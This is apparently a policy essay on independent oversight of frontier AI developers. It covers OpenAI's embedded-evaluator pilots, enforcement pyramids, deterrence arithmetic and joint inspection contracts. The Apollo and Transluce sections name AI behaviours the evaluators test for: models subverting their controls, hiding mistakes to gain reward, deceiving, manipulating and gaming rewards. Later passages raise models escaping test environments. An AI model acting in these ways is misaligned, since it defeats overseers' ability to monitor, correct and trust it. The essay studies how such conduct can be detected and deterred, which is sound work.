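**Appointment.** OpenAI chose all four groups. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Security checks are normal for work with unreleased models. But an evaluator can't easily send its toughest critic if the company can turn that person away, and nobody outside the company reviews the decision.

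Apollo Research has the most ambitious task. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plan to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests can't provoke the models into trying, that the models have not tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If all six work full-time, that is equivalent to one person working for two years, compared with six days on site for the Hugging Face investigation.

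Transluce has only six weeks, starting in early December, to examine whether OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and models gaming their rewards. The two organizations intend to follow this with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the one training run and with the access and resources that it and OpenAI agree on. The two also had a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

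The evaluators will see much more of the company's systems and records than outside testers normally do. Apollo can question versions of a model saved partway through training and examine the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received. Transluce can read models' full reasoning and test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI can still refuse access. Under Apollo's agreement, it can withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is useful because it lets readers notice if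 every refusal concerned the same system.

**Contact with staff.** OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

**Redaction and publication.** Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on its other three claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

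Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar redactions. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the most damaging restriction in its agreement. If Transluce found an unreleased model misbehaving as some did in the 2026 incidents, the public wouldn't learn of it from the report. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety work, will receive the full report.

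Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

These rules prevent crude bribes, but they don't stop a company from giving future work to a lenient evaluator, which was the problem in Gujarat. Goodfire is the most exposed to this pressure because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do valuable technical work, but its role is closer to a consultant's than an inspector's.

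Transluce's published terms contain no rule on who can end the pilot early or what happens to unfinished findings if someone does. It is therefore unclear from them whether the company could end the pilot soon after the evaluator finds something serious.

### When an employee tells Apollo about a fault

Suppose an engineer on OpenAI's approved list tells Apollo that, in one training run, the model got higher rewards when it hid its mistakes. This would count against Apollo's first claim, that training did not encourage subversion. Apollo can't simply publish what the engineer said. It needs OpenAI to attest to the information, meaning formally confirm it, or it has to establish the finding independently. There are three possible results:

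1. OpenAI attests to the fault. Apollo can then publish it, although OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential details, such as the code that calculated the rewards.
2. OpenAI declines to attest, and Apollo can't prove the fault. Apollo has to leave out the engineer's account, but it can publish that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.
3. Apollo proves the fault itself, perhaps by comparing the run's rewards with transcripts of the model's behaviour. It can then publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation, subject to the same redactions.

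One fair reason to require confirmation is that the engineer might have misunderstood the run or be describing a fault that a colleague had already fixed, and a public accusation would be hard to take back. But if OpenAI did not confirm the fault, readers would learn only that something was missing, not whether OpenAI had refused to confirm a real fault or had declined because the engineer was wrong.

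In the third case, Apollo is really independent only if it can see the right records. If the reward data came from a run outside the agreed period, or OpenAI withheld it as intellectual property, Apollo would be back in the second case, and OpenAI would control both the confirmation and the evidence that could replace it. Apollo could say publicly that it had not seen the data, which would put some pressure on OpenAI to hand it over.

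An engineer who is not on the approved list is in a worse position, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing the engineer's concern properly, and the company would find out who had come forward. Labour inspectors, by contrast, must protect the people who complain to them.

### Objections and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise in September and found them much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed really allowed to talk to employees. She wanted evaluators to interview employees, who can tell them what they are missing.

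Von Arx also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. This is probably the most important missing record, because formal documents contain what a company decided, but messages can show who objected, what people knew at the time and whether they followed the procedure. Staff also use Slack for personal matters, but evaluators could limit the intrusion on their privacy by searching only the channels about a particular training run.

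OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

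OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard, and a pilot is a sensible start while both sides are still learning how to protect secrets. But the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and already had a more detailed standard, AEF-1, for disclosing an evaluator's working terms. OpenAI could have adopted these or explained why it rejected particular conditions. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its report.

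Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so its pilot almost certainly does not meet Altman's promise. Mowshowitz concludes that the whole programme also falls short, though he welcomes the credible evaluators and useful investigations, which nobody had forced OpenAI to accept. He thinks the agreements may well satisfy the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord requires so little.

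The agreements still improve on OpenAI's earlier contracts in one respect. Apollo and Transluce can publish the conditions they work under and explain how those conditions limit their conclusions. Critics could make precise objections in November because the evaluators had published those limits.

### The dismissed researchers

Six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

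In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The researchers gave a different account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him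 of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that they followed a breach of trust, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not publish details of what the three had done. It claimed that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

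Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information, and a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets. But OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it and decided the penalty, and did not let anyone independent publicly test the result.

The researchers also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking it to keep working with outside evaluators and protect open discussion between them and OpenAI's staff. They warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR, and the November agreement shows that it did not end the relationship.

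The warning about frightened colleagues is harder to dismiss, because an employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to an evaluator has a strong reason to say less, even if OpenAI was justified. The obvious remedy is a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, together with an independent review before the company punishes anyone for such a conversation.

California's SB 53 gives limited help because it doesn't protect employees' reports to private evaluators such as METR. An employee who wanted protection for reporting a concern outside the company would have to take it to a government official, who might understand it less well than an evaluator working inside the company.

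### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic said in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, but that it was still working out what access Faculty would have and how Faculty would report its findings. Reuters reported in October that evaluators Anthropic had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got used to each other.

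That second rule is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control. A new evaluator may make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct them by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply. A right of approval also lets Anthropic block an accurate report. If the rule applied to Faculty, the public would have to trust Anthropic not to do so.

Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported embedding evaluators in September. The AI Evaluator Forum cites their posts and those of Amodei, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but none from Meta. These statements don't settle which evaluators can enter, what they can see or what they can publish. Google, Meta and xAI all promised an external auditor under the White House Accord, but they could keep that promise with an auditor who reads documents off-site.

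In early 2026 several developers also took part in a lighter kind of review. METR assessed them at the same time, using their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR sent each company a private report and that the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. Because the companies all went through the same exercise, readers can compare them more easily than they can compare the work of four evaluators who did different jobs at OpenAI.

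### How close this comes to a joint inspectorate

OpenAI's agreements have some of the features of a joint inspectorate, but OpenAI keeps most of the important decisions.

| Feature | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|
| Contractual access | Present, but OpenAI sets limits and decides on requests for more |
| Technical expertise | Present |
| Inspectors' control over reports | Partly present, subject to redaction and the limits on what they can publish |
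| Appointment together with another party | Missing |
| Funding from a common pool | Missing |
| Neutral settlement of disputes | Missing from Transluce's published terms, which end at a board committee |
| Agreed consequences and a check on corrections | Missing from Transluce's published terms |

The most important thing missing from OpenAI's arrangement is a second party like the unions in the Bangladesh Accord. The evaluators are outsiders, but no such party could demand a replacement if OpenAI chose badly, or bring a claim on the public's behalf if it broke the agreement.

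The dispute procedure has the same weakness. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is a better judge than the manager whose work Transluce is criticising, and it will have the unredacted report. But it belongs to the board of the foundation behind OpenAI, so it isn't as neutral as an arbitrator.

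Transluce's published terms also don't require OpenAI to stop a training run, correct a fault or let Transluce return to check the correction. OpenAI might do all three after a bad report, as its pauses in 2026 suggest, but it could refuse. If it did, an evaluator's strongest response would be to publish what it could and not come back. That would embarrass OpenAI but leave the model running with nobody from outside watching it.

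## Escalating sanctions and responsive regulation

A public regulator can do more than an embedded evaluator when a company ignores warnings, but it has to decide how hard to push and when. Responsive regulation is the theory that enforcement should start with persuasion and escalate according to how the company behaves. Ayres and Braithwaite developed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) to move beyond an old argument about whether companies obey only when threatened or can be persuaded.

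Each side was right about some companies. Braithwaite and his colleagues had interviewed executives and followed inspectors around nursing homes. They often saw managers agree to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, but some owners cared about residents only as far as it helped profits. Many managers cared about both residents and profits, and which one they acted on depended on the day and on how the inspector treated them.

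A regulator that punishes first wastes money and goodwill. A mining inspectorate that always prosecutes will spend more time in court than inspecting mines, and managers who feel insulted will start looking for loopholes. Inspectors who begin with friendly persuasion also learn more, because staff show them where the problems are. But a regulator that only persuades will be exploited. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US wartime price-control office, concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if they believed the 5% faced punishment. These figures are one official's impression, but responsive regulation depends on that middle group.

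### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged a regulator's responses in an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then escalates to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. The regulator moves up a step if a company refuses to cooperate and back down if the company reforms.

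A regulator needs intermediate penalties because it often can't use an extreme one. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can't do so over a minor breach, and the station knows this. Suppose there are five offences of increasing seriousness, and the regulator has only two penalties, suited to the third and fourth. It will let the first two offences go because both penalties are too harsh for them, while the fifth may be worth committing because both are too mild.

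Escalating penalties and inspections also make delay expensive. Without them, a company can often save money by holding out and negotiating, since at worst it has to do later what it should have done at once.

The regulator should keep its most severe sanction in reserve, rarely mentioning it but making sure everyone knows it exists. Ayres and Braithwaite called such a regulator a "benign big gun". They drew on a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group of agencies that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or closing a broadcaster, but hardly ever used them. The study could not measure how well these agencies achieved their goals, so some may simply have been timid.

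A threat also works only while companies believe it. British water-pollution inspectors were backed by only tiny fines, so they relied on making prosecution sound inevitable and terrible. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a country as litigious as the United States, and AI developers there have excellent lawyers.

### Enforced self-regulation

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself and moves to stricter systems if that fails. The next level is enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the state approves them. The company also enforces those rules, and the state steps in if it doesn't.

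California's SB 53 applies most of this arrangement to AI. Developers write their own safety frameworks, and the state can sue those that don't follow them. But the law doesn't require a regulator to approve the frameworks. If it had, Anthropic would have needed a regulator's consent each time it changed its AI research threshold.

Having an office approve each company's own rules keeps the main advantage of self-regulation, which is that rules can fit the company's systems and change as the technology does. But the office needs staff who can recognise a weak threshold, or it will approve whatever it receives. It must also answer quickly, so that a developer that finds a mistake in its rules doesn't have to wait a year to correct it.

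### The enforcement game

The political scientist John Scholz argued mathematically for mixing persuasion and punishment, even if companies care only about money. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating the other but both do badly if both cheat.

Two Californian pollution cases show what regulators and companies can gain or lose. One manufacturer persuaded its local agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions more than the scrubber the law required. The agency allowed the switch, which made the air cleaner and saved the company millions of dollars. In another district, a company fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber it legally could and ran it as inefficiently as possible.

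With the payoffs often used to teach the game, the choices look like this:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Both get 3 | Company gets 0, regulator gets 5 |
| Company evades | Company gets 5, regulator gets 0 | Both get 1 |

If they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Repeated meetings can change this if the regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means being flexible at first and then copying what the company did in the previous round.

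Suppose the company considers cheating once and then going back to compliance. It gets 5 now, but the regulator is strict in the next round, so it then gets 0. If it had complied throughout, it would have got 3 in each of those rounds. Everything after that is the same. Let *w* be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. Cheating doesn't pay if:

3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, so *w* ≥ 2/3

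The company therefore has to value the next round at least two thirds as much as the present one. The same threshold applies to the regulator, because its payoffs are the same. Cheating in every round is less tempting, because the company gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round. A *w* of one half is enough to prevent it.

*w* depends on how much less the company values money that arrives later and how likely it thinks another round is. Scholz estimated that an average industrial company values money due in a year at about 0.8 times the same amount now. If a round lasts a year, such a company must think another round is at least about 83% likely to keep *w* at two thirds, and it will cheat if it thinks the chance is lower.

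This is a serious problem if AI developers believe they are in a race that will soon end. A company that expects to gain a decisive lead within a year, after which rivals and regulators will hardly matter, has little reason to protect its relationship with an inspector. If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation can also break down earlier. Both sides will cheat in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the one before, and so on back to the start.

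A race also makes cheating more rewarding. If the payoff from cheating rises from 5 to 7, even a *w* of 1 is too low to prevent it. The threshold would return to two thirds only if the company's payoff in the round after the breach fell from 0 to −3. The regulator therefore needs harsher sanctions when the race is closer.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the regulator takes two years to discover a breach instead of one, Scholz's 0.8 falls to 0.64, just below two thirds. AI developers replace their models within months, so an inspector who finds a breach two years later may face a very different company and technology.

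The argument also fails if a single breach can cause irreversible harm. Tit-for-tat responds only after the first breach, which is acceptable if the public can recover from it. At a *w* of 0.8, cooperation that lasts forever is worth 15 points to the public and endless conflict is worth 5, so the public gains at most 10 points from trusting the company. A breach that loses the public 100 points would take away ten times the most it could gain, and no later punishment would undo the loss. If a stolen or escaped model could cause that kind of harm, somebody has to check the safeguards before the dangerous step.

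### How large a fine has to be

A simpler calculation shows whether a fine can deter a breach. If the company cares only about money, a breach does not pay when:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Detection here has to mean that the regulator finds the breach, proves it and collects the fine. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a safety test and releasing its model early. If the penalty were capped at $1 million, as it is for a single violation in California, the developer would keep $99 million even if it were certain to be caught. The state would have to prove more than 100 separate violations for the fines to exceed the gain.

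The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, would deter the breach if the chance of detection were more than one in six. That seems achievable for a regulator that can examine the model itself.

However, a delay would weaken the EU fine as a deterrent. If the fine arrives three years after the breach, a company using Scholz's discount rate would value $600 million at about $307 million, so the probability of detection would have to be about one in three to deter the breach. The Commission may also impose much less than the maximum, and a $60 million fine would not deter this breach even if detection were certain.

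Fines are only part of what a company stands to lose. A court can order it to change its conduct, and customers can leave. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue, though less in profit, if it had to withdraw its products everywhere for a month. In Bangladesh, the threat of lost orders was the main reason factories admitted inspectors.

Reputation matters too, and not only for financial reasons. Ayres and Braithwaite cite interviews with executives at large corporations that had been through scandals. Financial damage was not widespread, but the executives still cared deeply about what people thought of them and their companies.

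These losses count as part of the penalty. If a proven breach cost the developer $400 million in lost business as well as the $1 million fine, a detection probability of about 25% would be enough to deter the breach. Publicity that drives customers away can therefore make up for a weak statute. Taking away the profit from the breach, as California is trying to do in its lawsuit against OpenAI, works less well alone. If the company had to surrender the $100 million profit and pay the $1 million fine, it would still gain on average unless the chance of being caught was above 99%.

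### Capture and the third party

The relationship that lets a company and a regulator trust each other can also make the regulator too friendly. In Ayres and Braithwaite's Australian evidence, agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of them from that industry. This pattern is hard to interpret because it could mean that the two sides had learned to cooperate or that the companies had captured the regulator. An agency for frontier AI would probably have all four features.

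In Scholz's model, a captured agency has no reason to enforce strictly. In his example, strict enforcement gains the agency an extra 25 tons of pollution reduction, whatever the company does. If the agency values the political support it gets for being lenient more than those 25 tons, it will always be lenient and the company will always evade.

Agencies usually protect themselves by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, but both make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism instead, which brings a public-interest group into the relationship as a third party with three rights:

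- It sees all the information the regulator sees.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Workplace safety is the easiest example. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the visit and receives the report and later letters. If the inspector lets a dangerous machine keep running, the representative can take legal action. Ayres and Braithwaite reported that most Australian states had recently made similar reforms.

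No outside group has these rights under SB 53, which keeps developers' summaries of internal risks confidential and lets only the attorney general sue for penalties. The evaluators at OpenAI see some internal information, but their agreements don't let them take part in the state's dealings with the company or enforce the law.

The group could also be captured, or could pursue aims of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making its position contestable, so that rival groups can compete for the role and members can vote out leaders who get too close to the company. This is a sensible safeguard where several capable groups exist. In AI, many of the organisations with enough expertise also want access or work from developers, so the best candidate for the third seat may be a group that takes no evaluation contracts and hires its own technical advisers.

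To protect developers' secrets, the group would need a duty of confidentiality like a labour inspector's, and might have to inspect the most sensitive material at the regulator's office. But Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation, and AI developers have a lot of money.

### Tests of the theory

Researchers have found it hard to test responsive regulation because regulators seldom practise it as written. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations, and how they had responded. Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit-for-tat took place. Where it did, they found slight evidence that it changed what businesses did, but not what businesses thought about compliance.

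The study also tested a gentler version based on restorative justice, which tries to repair harm and restore relationships. The results were the other way round, with better attitudes but no change in behaviour, and the evidence for the better attitudes was clearer. A regulator might therefore need both, since penalties may secure compliance this year while fair treatment makes managers more willing to comply next year. The study relied on businesses' own perceptions, so it can't show with certainty what caused the changes.

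Fairness also mattered in Parker and Nielsen's research on Australia's competition regulator. Businesses that saw the regulator as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. When they saw it as both strong and fair, their attitudes improved as well. This supports the theory of responsive regulation, but only a minority of the businesses saw the regulator that way.

The Dutch food safety authority had trouble putting responsive regulation into practice. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found that inspectors handled comparable cases in different styles and often could not use the style that suited the case best. Businesses also tended to find the inspectors more coercive than the inspectors intended. A friendly warning can sound like a threat, so a first step meant to persuade may not feel like persuasion.

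Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reviews the evidence and concludes that officials need guidance or training to use this much discretion, because otherwise enforcement can become inconsistent or favour some companies. An AI regulator would find consistency easier, since one small team could handle every frontier developer. It should still publish its reasons for escalating, or each company will suspect that its rivals are getting better treatment.

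These studies give modest support to combining firmness with fairness, and they suggest that many regulators are neither consistently firm nor consistently fair. None of the studies shows that responsive regulation prevents more harm than a well-run alternative.

### Objections and replies

The legal scholar Christine Parker described a "compliance trap". A fine large enough to deter a company may be more than the company can pay or a court will impose, so the regulator also relies on moral condemnation. If business leaders and politicians don't think the conduct was wrong, they see the penalty as unfair and press the government to restrain the regulator. The regulator can avoid this opposition by treating the breach as a technical slip, but it loses the moral condemnation that was supposed to make up for the small fine.

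AI regulators could easily fall into this trap, given the federal government's opposition to state AI laws. But when they enforce a voluntary commitment, the company has already told the public that it ought to behave this way, so it will find it harder to call the standard unreasonable. It can still argue that circumstances have changed.

Another criticism is that the pyramid relies too heavily on whether a company is willing to cooperate. In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2007) argue that regulators should also respond to how a company operates and understands its problems, the institutions around the regulator, how different regulatory tools work together, whether the whole system is achieving its aims, and changes in any of these.

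The AI incidents of 2026 support this criticism. A regulator that asked only whether OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperative might have gone no further than a friendly conversation, and missed the gaps in their monitoring. Higher penalties would not have revealed the gaps either, because somebody had to look at what the monitoring didn't cover.

Baldwin and Black meant their approach to add to existing theories, so a regulator can use it with the pyramid. The disadvantage is that officials have many more things to judge, and the Dutch inspectors already differed when they had fewer. Before it escalates, a small AI office could start by asking whether the company knew about the fault and whether a penalty would help correct it.

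The most important objection for AI is that escalation may be too slow for severe hazards. A model could get out while the regulator is still sending a letter, waiting for a reply and considering a fine. Braithwaite would reply that starting with the mildest response is only a presumption. Ayres and Braithwaite also accept that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking company the regulator will deal with only once, and that the state can punish immediately when the offence is serious enough. A breach that could cause irreversible harm resembles a one-time encounter, because the regulator may have no useful chance to respond again.

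The regulator should separate stopping a danger from punishing a company. It can order a short halt while someone checks the safeguards, without accusing anyone of bad faith. If the company cooperates and the checks go well, the halt ends and there may be no penalty. An unnecessary halt could still delay a useful product and help a less careful rival, so the order should expire quickly unless the regulator can justify extending it.

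### A pyramid for AI commitments

The table sets out a pyramid of responses for enforcing AI developers' safety commitments, from mildest to most severe, with the powers that existed in December 2026.

| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| 1. Private warning with a date for a reply | Any regulator, auditor or evaluator. It needs no special power. |
| 2. Public warning that names the promise and the fault | Public officials, within confidentiality rules. Evaluators can do so only as far as their contracts allow. |
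| 3. Compulsory disclosure or testing | The European Commission can demand documents and test models. State attorneys general can subpoena documents and testimony. |
| 4. Binding plan to correct the fault, with an outside check | The Commission can make a company's offer binding. American authorities need a settlement or a court order. |
| 5. Fine | The Commission can impose one. California's attorney general has to win in court, and so will New York's from January 2027. |
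| 6. Halt on release, or withdrawal of a released model | The Commission, for the European market. In the United States, a court might order it. |
| 7. Halt on training | None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU clearly lets an official order one. An American court might do so at the end of a successful lawsuit. |

The regulator's first sanction should depend on the possible harm as well as the company's attitude. A late report should lead to a private warning. If a company has made a false statement about its safeguards, the regulator should go straight to compulsory disclosure, because it can no longer rely on the company's word. If a model has broken out of its test environment, the regulator should start by temporarily halting the work involved. It can then move to milder sanctions as the company cooperates, but only after someone has checked that the problem has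 been corrected.

The European Commission has the most complete range of escalating enforcement steps, so companies have good reason to answer its polite requests. The main weakness is in the strongest of these steps, because the AI Act's duties may not cover a model that a developer is still training or uses only internally.

American states have a large gap in their enforcement powers between a subpoena and a settlement or lawsuit. A power to order a correction by a fixed date, with a daily fine for delay, would be useful for the many faults that are too serious for a letter but too minor for a trial.

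Different authorities also control different steps. Black and Baldwin (2007) observe that enforcement is often spread across several regulators that struggle to coordinate. A developer that ignores a warning from California doesn't automatically face a recall in Europe, and the evaluator who first noticed the fault may not be free to tell either authority. Agreements to share evidence would help, because a company that refused to cooperate with one regulator could then expect the others to follow up.

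Sharing evidence would not create the missing power at the top of the pyramid, however. A legislature could let a regulator halt a particular training run for, say, 14 days and require a judge's approval for any extension. The regulator would also need people who can decide when to use that power. Braithwaite (2005) warned in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* that the harshest sanction, at the top of the pyramid, is expensive. He was writing about poorer countries, but the warning applies equally to New York's AI office, which is only starting to hire.

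## A joint inspection contract for AI developers

Garment unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke the Bangladesh Accord, but nobody has a contractual right to bring a claim if an AI developer breaks the White House Accord. A joint inspectorate for AI would therefore need someone on the other side of the contract whose interests differ from the developers'.

### Who could sign for the public

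A counterparty must be able to demand good terms, withhold something the developer needs, and get enough evidence to prove a breach. Seven candidates have some of these abilities.

| Candidate | Could demand | Could withhold | Could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers | The same checks on every signatory | Their own compliance | Technical faults, if they had access |
| Employees | Safer procedures and protected reporting | Their labour | Much of what happens inside the company |
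| Large customers | Safety terms in sales contracts | Orders | Faults in the products they use |
| Government as a buyer | Safety terms and audits | Public contracts | Whatever its contracts let it audit |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Records of large training runs | Computing power | Roughly how much computing a developer used, and when |
| Insurers | An inspection before they sell cover | Cover, or a low premium | Whatever their own inspectors find |
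| A public-interest body | Any term the developer will accept | Its public support | Little, without inspectors |

**Other developers** have an interest in checks on their rivals. In an essay for ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But rivals could agree to go easy on each other, and each would like to see the others' unreleased models, so they should sign the contract but leave enforcing it to someone else.

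**Employees** have more power than they usually use. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and he was back within days. But they used that power to bring back a chief executive, and many AI employees own shares that lose value if a release is late. US labour law requires employers to bargain with a union over pay and working conditions, but probably not over the danger their products pose to the public. An employee body would be most useful as a source of evidence.

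**Large customers** resemble the clothing brands in Bangladesh, but they have much less control over their suppliers. They also suffer little when a model attacks someone else during testing, and some have close ties to the developer. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that two new directors on both of OpenAI's boards run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers.

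Customers could still copy the Bangladesh Accord quite closely. They would promise a public-interest body to buy only from inspected developers, and the body could take a customer to arbitration for breaking that promise. No developer would have to sign. But the plan would need many large customers, and competition law can restrict group boycotts.

A government that buys AI can write safety terms into its contracts, and the United States has an unusually good way to enforce them. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Employees could therefore help enforce a safety promise in a federal contract, as long as the promise mattered to the government's decision to pay. But a government in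 a hurry for a military or intelligence tool may not insist on the terms.

**Cloud and chip suppliers** could stop a training run by cutting off its computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for cloud providers to keep records of AI work, verify it and enforce rules. Of 20 ways to control models after training, 15 already have some commercial technology behind them. But Ansari found that they are ready for use only where the company running the model cooperates, which an enforcer can't rely on.

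Suppliers also have conflicting financial interests. Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm in the 2025 restructuring, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft also sells OpenAI computing power and competes with it for customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, and Google trains rival models. A supplier may be too slow to cut off a developer it has invested in, or too quick to cut off one it competes with. Suppliers should therefore keep records and carry out an arbitrator's orders, but not decide who has broken the contract.

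Insurers put useful pressure on nuclear plants, but they have no reason to prevent losses above what they have agreed to pay. If a policy covers the first $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $50 billion one. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

**A public-interest body** has the most suitable aims but no commercial leverage. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking California's AI safety law, and that OpenAI disputed the accusation. The watchdog couldn't sue for penalties under that law. If it had been a party to a contract with OpenAI, it could have taken the dispute to an arbitrator for a ruling.

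None of the seven could do everything needed alone. In the most workable combination, a public-interest body holds the right to sue, employees supply evidence, and buyers and insurers give developers a reason to sign.

### The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

OpenAI has already signed safety terms with an official who acts for the public. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. It could do this only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, did not object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

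After more than a year of review and negotiation, the nonprofit kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by both sides, contains these main terms on safety:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits.
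- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. It can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
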